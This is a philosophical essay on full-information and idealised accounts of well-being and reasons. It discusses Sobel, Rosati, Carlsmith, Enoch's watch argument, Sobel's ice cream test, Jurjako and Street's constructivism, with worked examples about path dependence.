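In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the whole approach is unworkable, although he has since defended correcting people's desires in light of information. The difficulty is how the adviser could get the information. For example, a woman might have to choose between entering an enclosed convent and going to sea on a merchant ship.

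Even a very detailed description of both lives may not convey to her adviser what they are like. A person who has never prayed with conviction might read every nun's diary and still not know what prayer is like for the nuns. If the adviser can learn what the lives are like only from experience, she will have to live them.

Suppose the adviser spends forty years in the convent and then forty years at sea, remembering everything. After decades of silence, the noise of the crew affects her differently than it would affect the actual woman. Reversing the order creates a similar problem. Never having seen Valparaíso may be an essential part of the nun's life, and a retired sailor can't find out what that is like. In either order, the adviser learns what the second life is like for someone who has already lived the first, but the actual woman can't live one after the other.

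Erasing the adviser's memory between the lives lets her experience each as the actual woman would. But while she is in the convent or at sea, she has no other life to compare it with. If someone asks her at the end of each life which she prefers, she may well choose the convent as a nun and the ship as a sailor, with nobody to decide between the two verdicts. Giving her back both sets of memories doesn't obviously help, because the person who remembers them must have some character, and a devout woman would remember the convent differently from a restless one. Murphy quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations the account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

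Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about the adviser's personality. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) explains that choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, whereas choosing whether to live attentively and sympathetically or to stay firmly obtuse also decides which of her sensibilities will develop and which will weaken. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one. Norlin adds that Rosati shows that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, but does not prove that one is impossible.

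The blogger Gwern sets out Sobel's argument step by step in *Against utilitarianism* and collects several replies. Anton Tupa denies that the adviser has to live the lives, because he doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. If he is right, the adviser needs only a good enough description of each life. Yet people who have read a great deal about parenthood still change their minds about it once they have children. What they learn changes what they want, whether or not it is evaluative, and a full-information account is about what people would want.

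Stephen Campbell's reply, which Gwern also describes, gives the adviser an easier job. She compares lives two at a time, awards points, and judges only which of each pair was more satisfying from the inside. Campbell expects different advisers to agree roughly, much as a person can say which ice cream she enjoyed most without an exact scale. This is plausible, but the advisers agree because each life already felt a certain way before anyone compared the lives. They detect a fact that exists independently of them, as litmus paper detects acidity. A person might also reject the more satisfying life, for instance if it depended on her never finding out that her husband despised her.

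One could instead stop asking anyone to choose between the lives. According to *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, how good a life is for a person depends on how she feels about it while leading it, not on how she would have felt had she never led it. The woman's view as a nun then determines how good the convent is for her, and her view as a sailor determines how good the ship is. This avoids Sobel's difficulty about the adviser, but it gives up the idea that a preference between two lives determines which is better. The woman still has to choose, so she needs a common measure of how strongly she would approve of each life while leading it.

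Gwern responds that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, which no theory of ethics could provide, and that an adviser who is right most of the time would be useful enough. This response is sensible if the adviser supplies evidence about which life is better. A constructivist cannot give it, because if the adviser's preference makes one life better than the other, she cannot be wrong about which is better.

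Some lives can still be compared. One reader of Gwern's outline imagines two people who live for a single day. Alice reads a good book, while angry baboons beat Bob up all day. The reader thinks it would be silly to withhold judgement until someone had lived both days. Gwern answers that solving an easy instance of a problem does not show that the problem has a general solution. Both points seem right. Almost any adviser would prefer Alice's day, whatever the adviser had lived through before, so how the adviser got the information makes no difference here. It matters for careers, religions and marriages, because these shape the tastes by which an adviser judges them.

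### Whether the adviser speaks for the actual person

Even if a fully informed adviser is possible, the actual person may have no reason to care what that adviser wants. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. In Norlin's illustration, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to feel what the friends feel to grasp how much this hurts them. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, the wishes of an empathetic adviser may not move her, just as a person who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie even if an imaginary version of that person is obsessed with it.

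Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes why someone might want to keep the connection between a person's good and their motives. If my good had nothing to do with my motives, it would be puzzling why I should take an interest in it. Saying that everyone simply desires his own good, whatever it turns out to be, doesn't help, because that desire would also need explaining.

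The advice model handles some of the cases, as it did with the expensive wine. In one that Shemmer mentions, a labourer's informed self loves proving difficult theorems but need not want the labourer to spend his evenings on them. The case of the woman without empathy is harder, because her informed self's new concern for the friends may be what determines the advice.

Rosati is not sure how strong her objection is, and she does not insist that the adviser be the same person as the one advised. She requires that the informed standpoint address the concerns that led the actual person to seek it. If the blunt woman wants to know why her friends have stopped calling, she may listen to an adviser who understands the friends better than she does. Rosati still worries that becoming informed could introduce traits that ought to disqualify the adviser.

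Gerald Beaulieu is more sympathetic to full-information accounts in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997). He replies to Rosati that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are part of her motivational system. A woman who lacks empathy but wishes she were kinder would then have something in common with an empathetic adviser. If she is quite content with herself, Beaulieu's answer doesn't identify anything she shares with the adviser.

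Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require *all* the information. Rosati might accept an account that required everything the person is capable of knowing. That would remove the chameleon and perhaps the stranger. But people could still learn those things in more than one order.

### The same experiences in a different order

Shemmer describes a fully informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. Another self with the same information might have remained an unbeliever. If so, the question of what the actual person would want with full information has no determinate answer, like the question of how an untossed coin would have landed.

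The order in which someone learns things could produce such a difference. Suppose that Nadia, an accountant, has a wish to become a teacher with a strength of 1 and a wish to stay where she is with a strength of 5. She will leave only if her wish to teach rises above 5. A week in a classroom would add 2 to the strength of that wish, whatever it was before. The funeral of a colleague who kept postponing his plans would double it.

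| Order of experiences | Strength at first | After one | After both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral, then classroom | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | stay |
| Classroom, then funeral | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | leave |

Nadia has the same two experiences either way, ends with no false beliefs, and makes no mistake in reasoning. The verdicts differ because the funeral doubles whatever is already there, and more is there if the week in the classroom has already happened. This is path dependence, which means that the result of the procedure depends on the order or manner in which its steps are taken.

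If her wish starts at strength *x*, the two orders give 2*x* + 2 and 2*x* + 4. These results always differ by 2, but the verdicts differ only if *x* is above 0.5 and no higher than 1.5. If Nadia's wish had started at 2, it would have ended at 6 or 8, and she would have left in either case. So with only these two experiences, path dependence matters for fairly close choices. With more experiences, it can also matter for choices that are much less close. If there were three funerals, a week in the classroom before them would take her wish from 1 to 24, while the same week after them would leave it at 10.

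Repeating the experiences, as Brandt's patient repeats his, would not help. After the funeral and the classroom Nadia is at 4. A second round in the same order takes her to 8 and then 10, and now she leaves. The verdict therefore depends on when the procedure stops, and full information does not settle that either.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether fully informed preferences would behave like this, though ordinary preferences often seem to. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a man who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. The man moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met somebody else first, he might have ended up with quite different values.

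### Too many eligible idealisations

A full-information account leaves open more than the order of experiences. Carlsmith discusses a view that had been something like his best guess about the nature of value: what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value, and it is valuable *because* that version would value it. His difficulty with the view is that a great many idealisations seem equally eligible, and some produce results that are hard to recognise as versions of any person.

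Carlsmith points out that a being with full information would need memory and intelligence far beyond any human's, and he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world filled with tiny mirror-like machines that compute something he can only compare to happiness or abstract jazz. As far as galaxy Joe can explain, the result is not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe gravely tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may appreciate something precious that Carlsmith can't, or the process that made galaxy Joe may have gone wrong.

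A smaller example raises the same doubt. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether his ideal self has read it. After reading it he would call the change an insight, but now he might call it brainwashing. One possible test for telling insight from brainwashing is whether the same method could have persuaded him of anything, as a sufficiently gifted orator might. Carlsmith finds this test too narrow, because the novel's effect depends on its content. The test also casts doubt on attachments that nobody wants to dismiss, such as people's fondness for whatever town they happened to grow up in.

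Full information has an advantage over other ideal conditions because someone who has it need not hesitate in case she learns something new. Carlsmith finds this appealing. But people who define value by an ideal procedure usually do so because they think facts alone cannot determine what anyone should want for its own sake. If some of the facts can't do this, it is hard to see why all of them could. The fully informed person still has to decide, for example, how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition that conflicts with it. A physicist can favour simple theories if they tend to be true, but the fully informed person can't favour simple principles for the same reason, because on this view there is no truth about value until the procedure produces it.

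We also cannot pick the right idealisation by asking whether the person it produces would endorse it. Carlsmith argues that such endorsement is too easy to obtain. Someone who brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips could presumably also make him grateful for it. Nadia might likewise approve of whichever order she had followed, because that order would have shaped what she now wanted.

### What to do when informed selves disagree

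Carlsmith allows that the eligible procedures might all converge, but he offers this as a hope, and there is little evidence about what minds far larger than ours would want.

If a person's informed selves do not converge, one can accept that some questions about what that person has reason to do have no answer. Many useful words are vague, and some men are clearly bald even though others are borderline cases. A reader of Gwern's outline suggests that if some informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable. On this response, Nadia would make no mistake whether she stayed or left. This is plausible, and Williams too was willing to accept a good deal of indeterminacy. But the response gives no guidance in the choices for which people most wanted an ideal adviser. It may also involve more indeterminacy than the comparison with baldness suggests,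 because a person's whole career or religion could be a borderline case.

A stricter version counts only the verdicts that all paths agree on. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and says that none of the remotely plausible ones would. If he took up brick-eating now, he would therefore be making a mistake, even though those selves disagree about much else. So this version leaves some room for error without an independent standard. But it gives Nadia no verdict, and its results depend on which paths are eligible. If brainwashing counts as a path, unanimity will be very rare, and anyone who excludes brainwashing has to say what is wrong with it. Agreement might also come about in a disturbing way. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that every version of him adopts it on the way to full information. It is hard to call this a misfortune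 if value is defined by what those versions agree on.

The agent's present attitudes could determine the path instead. This fits the thought in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that the ends by which we evaluate someone's life must not be completely alien to her own. If Nadia now thinks that people should try a job before they let a funeral affect them, the classroom comes first and she should leave. Carlsmith sees three problems. People have conflicting attitudes about procedures, just as they do about careers, and those attitudes may vary with the weather or with what they had for breakfast. It is also unclear why attitudes about procedures should override a person's other attitudes, since a wish to be rid of a spiteful desire is only another desire. Most seriously, the agent can no longer be wrong about the procedure. Some people would happily choose one that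 fixed their present beliefs permanently and shut out further evidence, and we want to be able to say that they chose badly.

A comment on the essay suggests taking small steps, each of which the person at the previous stage would approve. The first steps might be uncontroversial, such as giving Nadia a month's rest before she thinks about anything. This seems the best form of the proposal, and Carlsmith accepts it as a useful heuristic. But the commenter concedes that even early steps can shift the balance between conflicting desires, so small steps can still lead to different answers.

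Finally, one could give each path a weight and combine the results. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI weights an agent's possible continuations in a similar way. Let *w* be the weight on the order in which Nadia visits the classroom first, and 1 − *w* the weight on the other. The average strength of her wish to teach is then 6*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 2*w*, which exceeds 5 only if *w* is more than a half. With equal weights it is exactly 5, and she stays. Weighting always yields a number, but here whether that number exceeds 5 depends only on which path gets more weight. Anyone who gives the classroom-first path more weight needs a reason other than the information it contains, since both paths contain the same information. One could count how many nearby possibilities lead to each path, but being more likely to follow a path does not obviously make its result more authoritative.

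Carlsmith concludes that picking an idealisation is at least partly a matter of choice, and that a person need not think of it as discovering a standard that already applied to him. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend may refuse to follow such a self, even if every procedure led to it. What the friend would become is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

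Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from arbitrary picking, though he notes that the chooser is not indifferent. The proposal also changes what counts as an error. Suppose Nadia decides to be guided by what she would want after the classroom and then the funeral, and she would want to leave her job. Staying then goes against her own decision. But if she learns of this result and drops the procedure because of it, on Carlsmith's view she is free to do so, and the procedure can no longer make her wrong to stay.

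## The watch and the ice cream test: why correct the agent's responses at all

People who argue about what Nadia should learn first, or about what a galaxy-sized brain would want, agree that a person's present desires need some correction before they can determine her reasons. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what justifies correcting them at all.

Enoch's main example is a watch. Someone who wants to know the time should look at a watch with charged batteries and a clean mechanism, because a neglected one may be wrong. The time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the reading did determine the time, then, as Enoch puts it, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". New batteries might then change the time without making the watch more accurate.

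Height works the same way. A parent measuring a child's height takes the child's shoes off first, because the height doesn't depend on the pencil mark on the door frame. If the mark determined the height, thick soles would make the child taller rather than make the measurement wrong.

Many accounts of reasons and value are response-dependent: they hold that certain of our responses, such as desires, make the normative facts what they are. On these accounts an answer is right because the procedure gives it, as with the cricket vote. Yet their defenders seldom accept people's responses as they are. Much as we want a watch to have good batteries, they want the person responding to have full information, imagine vividly or be free from error.

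### The argument

Enoch directs his objection at every response-dependent account that imposes ideal conditions, whether it concerns well-being, reasons or morality. Applied to reasons, it runs roughly as follows:

1. On an idealised-procedure account, an agent's responses under ideal conditions make her reasons what they are. They do not merely indicate them.
2. The concerns that lead philosophers to tie reasons to an agent's responses favour her actual responses, so it is ad hoc to replace these with corrected ones unless something justifies the correction.
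3. The ordinary justification for correcting a response is that the correction makes it a more reliable guide to a fact that does not depend on it.
4. Given premise 1, an idealised-procedure account cannot use this justification.
5. The account has no other adequate justification.
6. Its ideal conditions are therefore ad hoc.

A philosopher could accept the conclusion without believing in independent facts about reasons, by letting the agent's actual, uncorrected desires determine her reasons. But then the man with the petrol would have a reason to drink it, and Enoch thinks such accounts get far too many cases wrong to be worth defending. The argument therefore presents a dilemma for subjectivists, who hold that an agent's own desires or similar attitudes ground her reasons or her good. They can either keep a well-motivated theory that gets these cases wrong or improve its verdicts with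 corrections they can't justify.

### What could justify the corrections

Premise 5 is that no other justification for correcting the agent's responses works, so Enoch has to go through the candidates. He considers four, and the watch example already rules out one of them, greater reliability. Someone who believes in independent reasons can say that an informed person is better at detecting them, but this answer isn't available to someone who believes that the informed person's desires *make* the reasons, because then there was nothing to detect.

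The corrections might instead be justified by their results. A theory has extensional adequacy if it agrees with the verdicts about particular cases that we are confident of, and theories based on informed desires do this much better than theories based on actual ones. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that an informed-desire theory gets every such case right. He still wants a further rationale, because many theories could fit the same verdicts. Suppose one theory counts what people would want with full information, and another counts what they would want with full information and a good night's sleep. Both might get all the familiar cases right, so those cases would not help us choose between them.

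Sobel doubts that people were ever attracted to informed desires as a way to rig a theory to give certain answers. Critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, and anyone rigging a theory would surely have chosen a condition with more predictable results. This is a fair point about motives, but it doesn't show that the corrections are justified. A theorist can also fit the theory to the cases he is sure of without knowing what it implies about the others.

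David Lewis suggested that ordinary practice justifies correcting the agent's responses. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the resulting desire more. They trust their desires most in matters of taste, where they have usually tried the options. They also think that they can be wrong about their reasons and that other people can give them good advice. An idealised-procedure account seems to describe this practice rather well.

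Enoch replies that ordinary thinking about value is realist, and that this explains the practice better. He thinks people imagine an option more fully because they believe, perhaps without noticing, that doing so helps them detect value that is there anyway. Even if that belief is false, it is still their reason for the practice, so a philosopher who thinks it false can't cite the practice in support of the corrections.

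His example of an ideal prophet shows the difficulty. Suppose a community settles questions about religious duty by consulting a prophet in a trance. It listens only if he has fasted for three days and ignores anything he says after drinking, because it believes that a god speaks through a fasting prophet and not through a drunk one. A philosopher who believes in no god proposes that religious duties just are whatever the prophet would pronounce in a trance after a proper fast. He points out that his theory matches the community's practice exactly, but he has rejected the only reason anyone had for requiring the fast. If the trance constitutes the duty, he needs to explain why a drunken trance would not constitute one equally well.

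The comparison works only if people who correct their desires think of value as independent. The worshippers would say so if asked. But someone who rents a cottage for a month before moving to the coast may only want to know whether she would like living there, and few people believe that one flavour of ice cream is the best whatever anyone thinks of it. Enoch's explanation is least convincing in matters of taste, where Lewis found the practice clearest. It is more convincing for moral questions, where many people think there are correct answers.

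He concedes much more to the fourth candidate, a revisionary theory. A revisionary theorist admits that the ordinary understanding of value is confused, perhaps because it assumes independent facts that don't exist, and proposes to replace it with something close enough to serve most of the same purposes. The prophet's community, for example, might lose its faith but still want common rules about festivals and fasting, and it could keep the old procedure for producing them. It would not need to explain the three-day fast as a way of hearing a god, because the fast would be part of a practice its members had decided to keep.

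Enoch accepts that his argument is not a problem for a theory of this kind, though he does not say that the theory has no other problems. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Lewis, Railton and Williams, who are among the best-known defenders of ideal conditions, offered their accounts in a revisionary spirit. But a revisionary theorist also has to show that the ordinary understanding is defective and then decide which parts of it to keep. If the community keeps the fast but drops the ban on drinking, a dissenter can ask why, and the answer can't be that the new procedure is a better way of hearing the god.

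### The ice cream test

Sobel rejects premise 5, the claim that no other justification is available. He thinks Enoch overlooked the obvious one, that the corrections give the agent an accurate idea of her options.

His example is a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers have her clean her palate between flavours, so that toothpaste or the last spoonful does not affect the next. They keep her about equally hungry each time and vary the order. They can run the test double-blind, so that neither she nor they know which flavour she is eating. The testers do not choose these conditions to reach a particular answer, and they do not need to know beforehand which flavour ought to win.

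To see what varying the order does, suppose that the taster would give peach 7 out of 10 and liquorice 6.5 if she were equally hungry for both, but that whichever flavour she tastes first gets an extra point because she is hungrier then.

| Order | Peach | Liquorice |
|---|---|---|
| Peach first | 7 + 1 = 8 | 6.5 |
| Liquorice first | 7 | 6.5 + 1 = 7.5 |
| Average of both | 7.5 | 7 |

If she tastes only once, with liquorice first, liquorice wins. Tasting in both orders puts peach ahead by 0.5, the same margin as when she is equally hungry. The testers could have adopted the rule about order without any opinion about peach. This answers an objection that Sobel quotes from Arthur Ripstein. Ripstein argued that there are so many possible ideal conditions that we can choose between them only by looking at their results, which requires an independent standard.

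The tester is trying to get right what eating each ice cream would be like for the taster, not which one she should prefer. Sobel thinks that ideal conditions for desires have the same purpose. He takes from Sidgwick the idea of a "perfect forecast" of an option, which covers both the facts about it and what it would be like to live with. Suppose a student wants to be a judge because he pictures himself in a robe, ruling on great questions, but most of the work is reading contracts. He wants to be a judge in the ordinary sense, but Sobel would say that his desire is for the job as he falsely imagines it. If wanting something is what makes it good for a person, he has to want the thing as it really is.

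The prophet also illustrates this reply. Even if his pronouncements constitute religious duties, the worshippers should make sure that he has heard the question. If someone asks about the harvest and he thinks the question is about a marriage, he answers a different question rather than misreporting a duty that already existed. The worshippers can therefore insist that he hear properly without supposing that there is a duty for him to detect, though the need for him to hear the question would not justify the three-day fast.

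### Whether the test escapes the watch argument

I take premise 3 to be true of the ice cream test, in a way that does Sobel no harm.

The clean palate helps the taster track the flavour of the ice cream, which does not depend on her response, although which flavour is her favourite does. An account can deny that there are independent facts about reasons and still accept independent facts about jobs, drinks and ice cream. So the test brings in a standard of accuracy for the agent's idea of the object, but leaves open what she should want once that idea is accurate.

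The standard is still incomplete. Peach ice cream really does taste bad right after toothpaste. The testers remove the toothpaste because they want to know about eating ice cream in ordinary circumstances, but they should leave it in for someone who always brushes her teeth before dessert. This is not a problem, since the description of the option determines the right conditions. It is harder to say which truths about an option belong in the forecast, because the idea of wanting a thing as it really is does not determine which of its features count. A vivid and accurate picture of digestion might put a man off a delicious dinner. If the forecast covers only what the dinner would be like for him, he should eat it. But a forecast limited in this way would also leave out the fact that a woman's husband secretly despises her, and she may well think that this bears on whether she wants the marriage.

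Sobel discusses a different worry, raised by an anonymous referee. The taster presumably wanted all along a flavour she would enjoy, so the test only tells her how to get it. If so, the example supports correcting beliefs about means, as in the case of the petrol, but not changing what someone wants for its own sake. Donald Hubin defends a similar view. He bases reasons on people's actual intrinsic desires (what they want for its own sake) and uses information only to work out how to satisfy them. On his view, if a man gets what he thought he wanted and is disappointed, this is a sign that he never intrinsically desired it.

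Sobel answers that Enoch can't rely on this worry, because Enoch says that Hubin too must explain why only some desires count. That is a good reply to Enoch, but it doesn't answer the worry for anyone who sides with Hubin. The student who wants to be a judge is a better case for Sobel than the ice cream is, because he may want the position for its own sake and still have a false idea of it.

The justification also depends on whether anyone could have the perfect forecast. Sobel says that an ideal condition loses this support to the extent that it can't provide one, and his earlier argument about sampling whole lives gives reason to doubt that anyone could have one. The taster can try the flavours in both orders because the effect of a spoonful of peach wears off within minutes, but the effects of forty years in a convent don't. So the ice cream test gives most support to correcting desires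 about food and drink, and much less to correcting desires about careers and religions, where people disagree most about how to correct them.

Accuracy about the options also doesn't justify every ideal condition that philosophers have proposed. For instance, it doesn't obviously support making an agent's desires coherent. Sobel mentions a broader justification, in the spirit of Hume, on which the role of reason is to discover what is true, so desires formed in the light of all the facts are as rational as desires can be. He sets it aside, partly because Williams and Lewis never asked for all the facts. Hallvard Lillehammer also objects that "rational" is itself a normative word, so someone who wants to explain normative facts in other terms can't use it without first explaining it in those terms.

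### Whether actual desires come first

Sobel also rejects premise 2, the claim that the concerns behind these theories favour actual responses. Enoch bases this premise on what the theories' proponents wanted. Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do, and the people who act are actual people. Railton wanted a person's good to suit that person and not be alien to him, so Lonnie's good must suit the actual Lonnie. Enoch suspects that if actual desires had given the right verdicts, nobody would have looked any further, which makes the ideal conditions look like an ad hoc fix.

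Enoch grants that if the motivating concerns were neutral between actual and ideal responses, the ideal responses' better verdicts would be justification enough. So if premise 2 fails, extensional adequacy, which he had rejected as insufficient, is sufficient after all, and premise 5 also fails.

Sobel's everyday examples against the premise are rather effective. A woman who has never tried butter pecan ice cream has no desire for it, but if she would love it, it suits her. Parents who tell a child "try it, you might like it" appeal to the child's own tastes rather than an outside standard. People who arrive in a strange town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be very odd to refuse to ask because the answer might give them new desires. Williams required only that a reason be *capable* of motivating someone who deliberates soundly. If he had required reasons to motivate people as they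 are, he could not have allowed that people sometimes fail to be moved by the reasons they have.

Counting all of a person's actual desires doesn't even keep her good close to her. Many smokers hate their craving for cigarettes and wish it would go away. A theory that gives the craving the same authority as their other desires ties their good to something they already regard as alien. Sobel concludes that Enoch's default defeats its own purpose, and this seems right. It doesn't follow that informed desires are always closer to the agent, as the case of the woman with blunt manners and an empathetic adviser showed, but the subjectivist only needs it to be an open question which desires fit the agent best.

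Enoch does not accept the reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He describes the views he opposes as letting some of our responses, but rarely all of them, constitute the normative facts. On this description, his challenge applies to any selection among responses, hypothetical or not, including Sobel's selection of desires that are accurately directed at their objects. Sobel can answer that he selects these desires because the theory is about wanting *this* option, and a misinformed desire is for something else. That answer seems good enough when the agent has false beliefs about an option. It is less good for the dinner and the marriage, where she has no false belief about what the experience would be like and the question is which further truths to give her.

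Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks that critics and defenders both wrongly treat idealisation as having a single role in a subjectivist theory. He argues that the core of subjectivism requires idealised pro-attitudes (desires and other attitudes in favour of something), though not idealised in the way most subjectivists suppose. He rejects premise 2 as well, since on his view a subjectivist who idealises is not departing from a default that favours unaltered attitudes.

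Two cases show how the roles might differ. A month on a fishing boat may give someone a desire she never had. Pointing out that two of her present values conflict, and asking which she would give up, adds nothing from outside and may only clarify what she already cares about. A theory that allowed only the second kind of correction would have a better claim to describe the actual person's own reasons. But it would have to deal with someone like Joe, who can make his values consistent either by giving up cigarettes or by caring less about his health.

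### Colours and normal conditions

In *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2024) defends a response-dependent account of reasons against Enoch. On this account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact in conditions where she is rational. A disposition is a fact about what a person or thing would do in given circumstances.

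Dispositions are defined relative to normal conditions. A brittle glass normally breaks when struck, but if an angel puts a protective belt around it, it will survive the blow and still be brittle. Similarly, Jurjako says, a person who is not moved by a fact may still have a reason, because something may have interfered with her rationality. This explains why his account mentions conditions, but not yet why they should be conditions of rationality rather than, say, the conditions people are usually in.

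Jurjako has two answers to Enoch, and the more ambitious one uses colour. In it, he grants that people ordinarily assume independent facts when they talk about reasons, and he defends a revisionary account. Enoch had said that even a revisionary theorist can't appeal to greater reliability, the justification that works for the watch. Jurjako denies this, so he rejects premise 4.

The science of vision gives some grounds for doubting that colours are properties objects have in themselves, as they appear to be. Wavelengths of light form a line, whereas the hues people see form a circle, in which red shades through orange into yellow, and on through green and blue back to red. Lights made up of different wavelengths can also look exactly the same to a normal observer (metamerism), so the colours people see do not each correspond to a single wavelength. One response is that an object has a colour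 because it tends to produce a certain experience in people with normal vision under certain viewing conditions. Jurjako does not insist that this theory of colour is correct, since his purposes only require it to be respectable.

If a shirt's colour consists in how it would look to normal observers in suitable light, people can still be wrong about it. A white shirt looks red under a red lamp, and taking it to the window is a sensible way to find out its colour, because better light makes looking more reliable. Similarly, even if someone's reasons consist only in what she would want if she were rational, her present desire for the judge's job could be a poor guide to them.

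This shows that a response-dependent account can distinguish appearance from reality, but it answers a slightly different question from Enoch's. A town might decide that its official time is whatever the town hall clock would show if wound every morning. On a day when the caretaker forgets, the clock is wrong about official time, and winding it makes it more reliable. We can still ask why the town chose a wound clock. The answer to this kind of question hardly matters for colour. Daylight is common and convenient, and if people had settled on candlelight, they would have sorted some shirts differently and been no worse off. But it matters a great deal for reasons, because a different choice of conditions can change whether Nadia has reason to stay in her job or leave it. Full information also isn't a normal condition like daylight, since nobody has it.

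Jurjako's other answer applies to accounts that don't aim to revise anything. He argues that ordinary talk about reasons assumes only that people can be mistaken about their reasons, not that there are independent facts, and that a condition of rationality allows for such mistakes. He therefore rejects premise 5. He distinguishes this from an appeal to extensional adequacy because he wants to account for the general possibility of error, not for particular verdicts.

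The distinction is hard to maintain. An account based on actual desires also allows people to be mistaken about their reasons, since they can be mistaken about what they want. A man might believe that he wants to be reconciled with his brother when all he wants is an apology. But such an account can't allow the drinker's kind of mistake, where he knows what he wants but not what is in the bottle. Allowing for that kind of mistake requires ideal conditions, and we want to allow for it because the verdict about the petrol is so obviously correct. Without the particular verdicts, then, the general possibility of error gives us little reason to appeal to ideal conditions.

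In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) answers several critics of the book, including Yifan Sun, who worried that it is arbitrary to stop at the claim that facts become reasons through our concerns under certain conditions. Jurjako replies that his view is simple and coherent, and makes it unsurprising that the things people care about deeply give them reasons. This explains why reasons should depend on caring, but not why they should depend on what people would care about in some conditions rather than others, which was Enoch's question.

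He keeps the idea of rationality fairly thin, close to taking effective means to one's ends, and he does not expect all rational agents to agree. He leaves part of the idea open for people to refine and negotiate in the light of their experience and dealings with one another. In his *Précis of the Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026), Jurjako adds that it may be an open question whose conception of the rational person is decisive. Two people could then agree about every fact of Nadia's situation and about how she would respond in any conditions, and still disagree about whether she has a reason to leave, because they disagree about which conditions count as rational.

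## The coherent Caligula: an agent whose own standards endorse cruelty

Even if subjectivists could justify every correction to an agent's responses, the corrected agent might still have appalling values. In *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, Gibbard (1999) imagines a version of the cruel Roman emperor Caligula who aims solely to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs, makes no errors in reasoning and has no conflicting aims.

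If he were less well informed, he could make mistakes by his own standards. He might have a man flogged who secretly enjoys it, or quickly kill someone he could have tormented for years. But correcting such mistakes only makes him better at cruelty. Picturing his victims' pain more vividly wouldn't make him less cruel, since their pain is what he wants, and Brandt's therapy would probably leave that aim intact. Some sequences of experiences might make him gentle, but nothing in his present judgements favours those over sequences that might not.

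A procedure that starts from Caligula's judgements and removes only errors of fact and logic will not remove his aim. It could rule out his aim only if making judgements about reasons already involved some commitment that he has overlooked. Constructivists disagree about whether making such judgements involves a commitment of this kind.

### Ann and the blades of grass

Sharon Street thinks being a reason involves very little. Guardo quotes her 2008 definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. Slightly reworded, it says that what makes X a reason for A to do Y is that the judgement "X is a reason for A to do Y" withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgements about reasons.

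The word "other" matters because, as Sankaran (2014) explains in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, the standpoint contains all of A's judgements about reasons except the one under examination. No judgement can be used to support itself, but each is examined in turn. Street wants a constructivism that exempts nothing from this examination, not even the freedom and equality that Rawls takes for granted.

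Street's example is Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Ann does have a reason to buy one, because it would help her add up the counts from previous days. Street finds no mistake in the counting itself, however odd it looks, because nothing else Ann values gives her a reason not to do it.

Street speaks of judgements rather than desires because a person can hold conflicting desires more easily than conflicting judgements. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a blog post summarising her article, describes her example of a man who will die unless a surgeon amputates his diseased leg. He can want both to live and to keep his leg. But if he judges that he has conclusive reason to stay alive, he can't also judge, while aware of these facts, that he has no reason at all to have the operation.

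Caligula passes Street's test rather too easily. If we set aside his judgement that other people's suffering is worth pursuing, his remaining judgements, about dungeons and racks, all depend on it. His aim survives scrutiny only because he has no independent judgement that could count against it.

### Deriving the rules from what judging is

Street needs rules for deciding when a judgement withstands scrutiny. She can't just declare that people ought to be consistent, because that would be a normative truth independent of anyone's standpoint. Instead, she derives the rules from what it is to make a judgement about reasons. Her example is a person who claims to judge that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that flying is the only way to do so, and that she has no reason whatever to board a plane. Street thinks nobody can hold all three attitudes at once in full awareness,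 so someone who claimed to would not really be judging that she has conclusive reason to get there.

*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, reconstructs how Street gets from there to a conclusion about reasons. Applied to the traveller, it runs:

1. If she judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome, judges that flying is the only way and attends fully to the matter, she judges that she has a reason to fly.
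2. If flying is in fact the only way, then by her own lights she has a reason to fly, even if she doesn't know that it is the only way.
3. The judgement that she has a reason to fly therefore withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements.
4. She therefore has a reason to fly.

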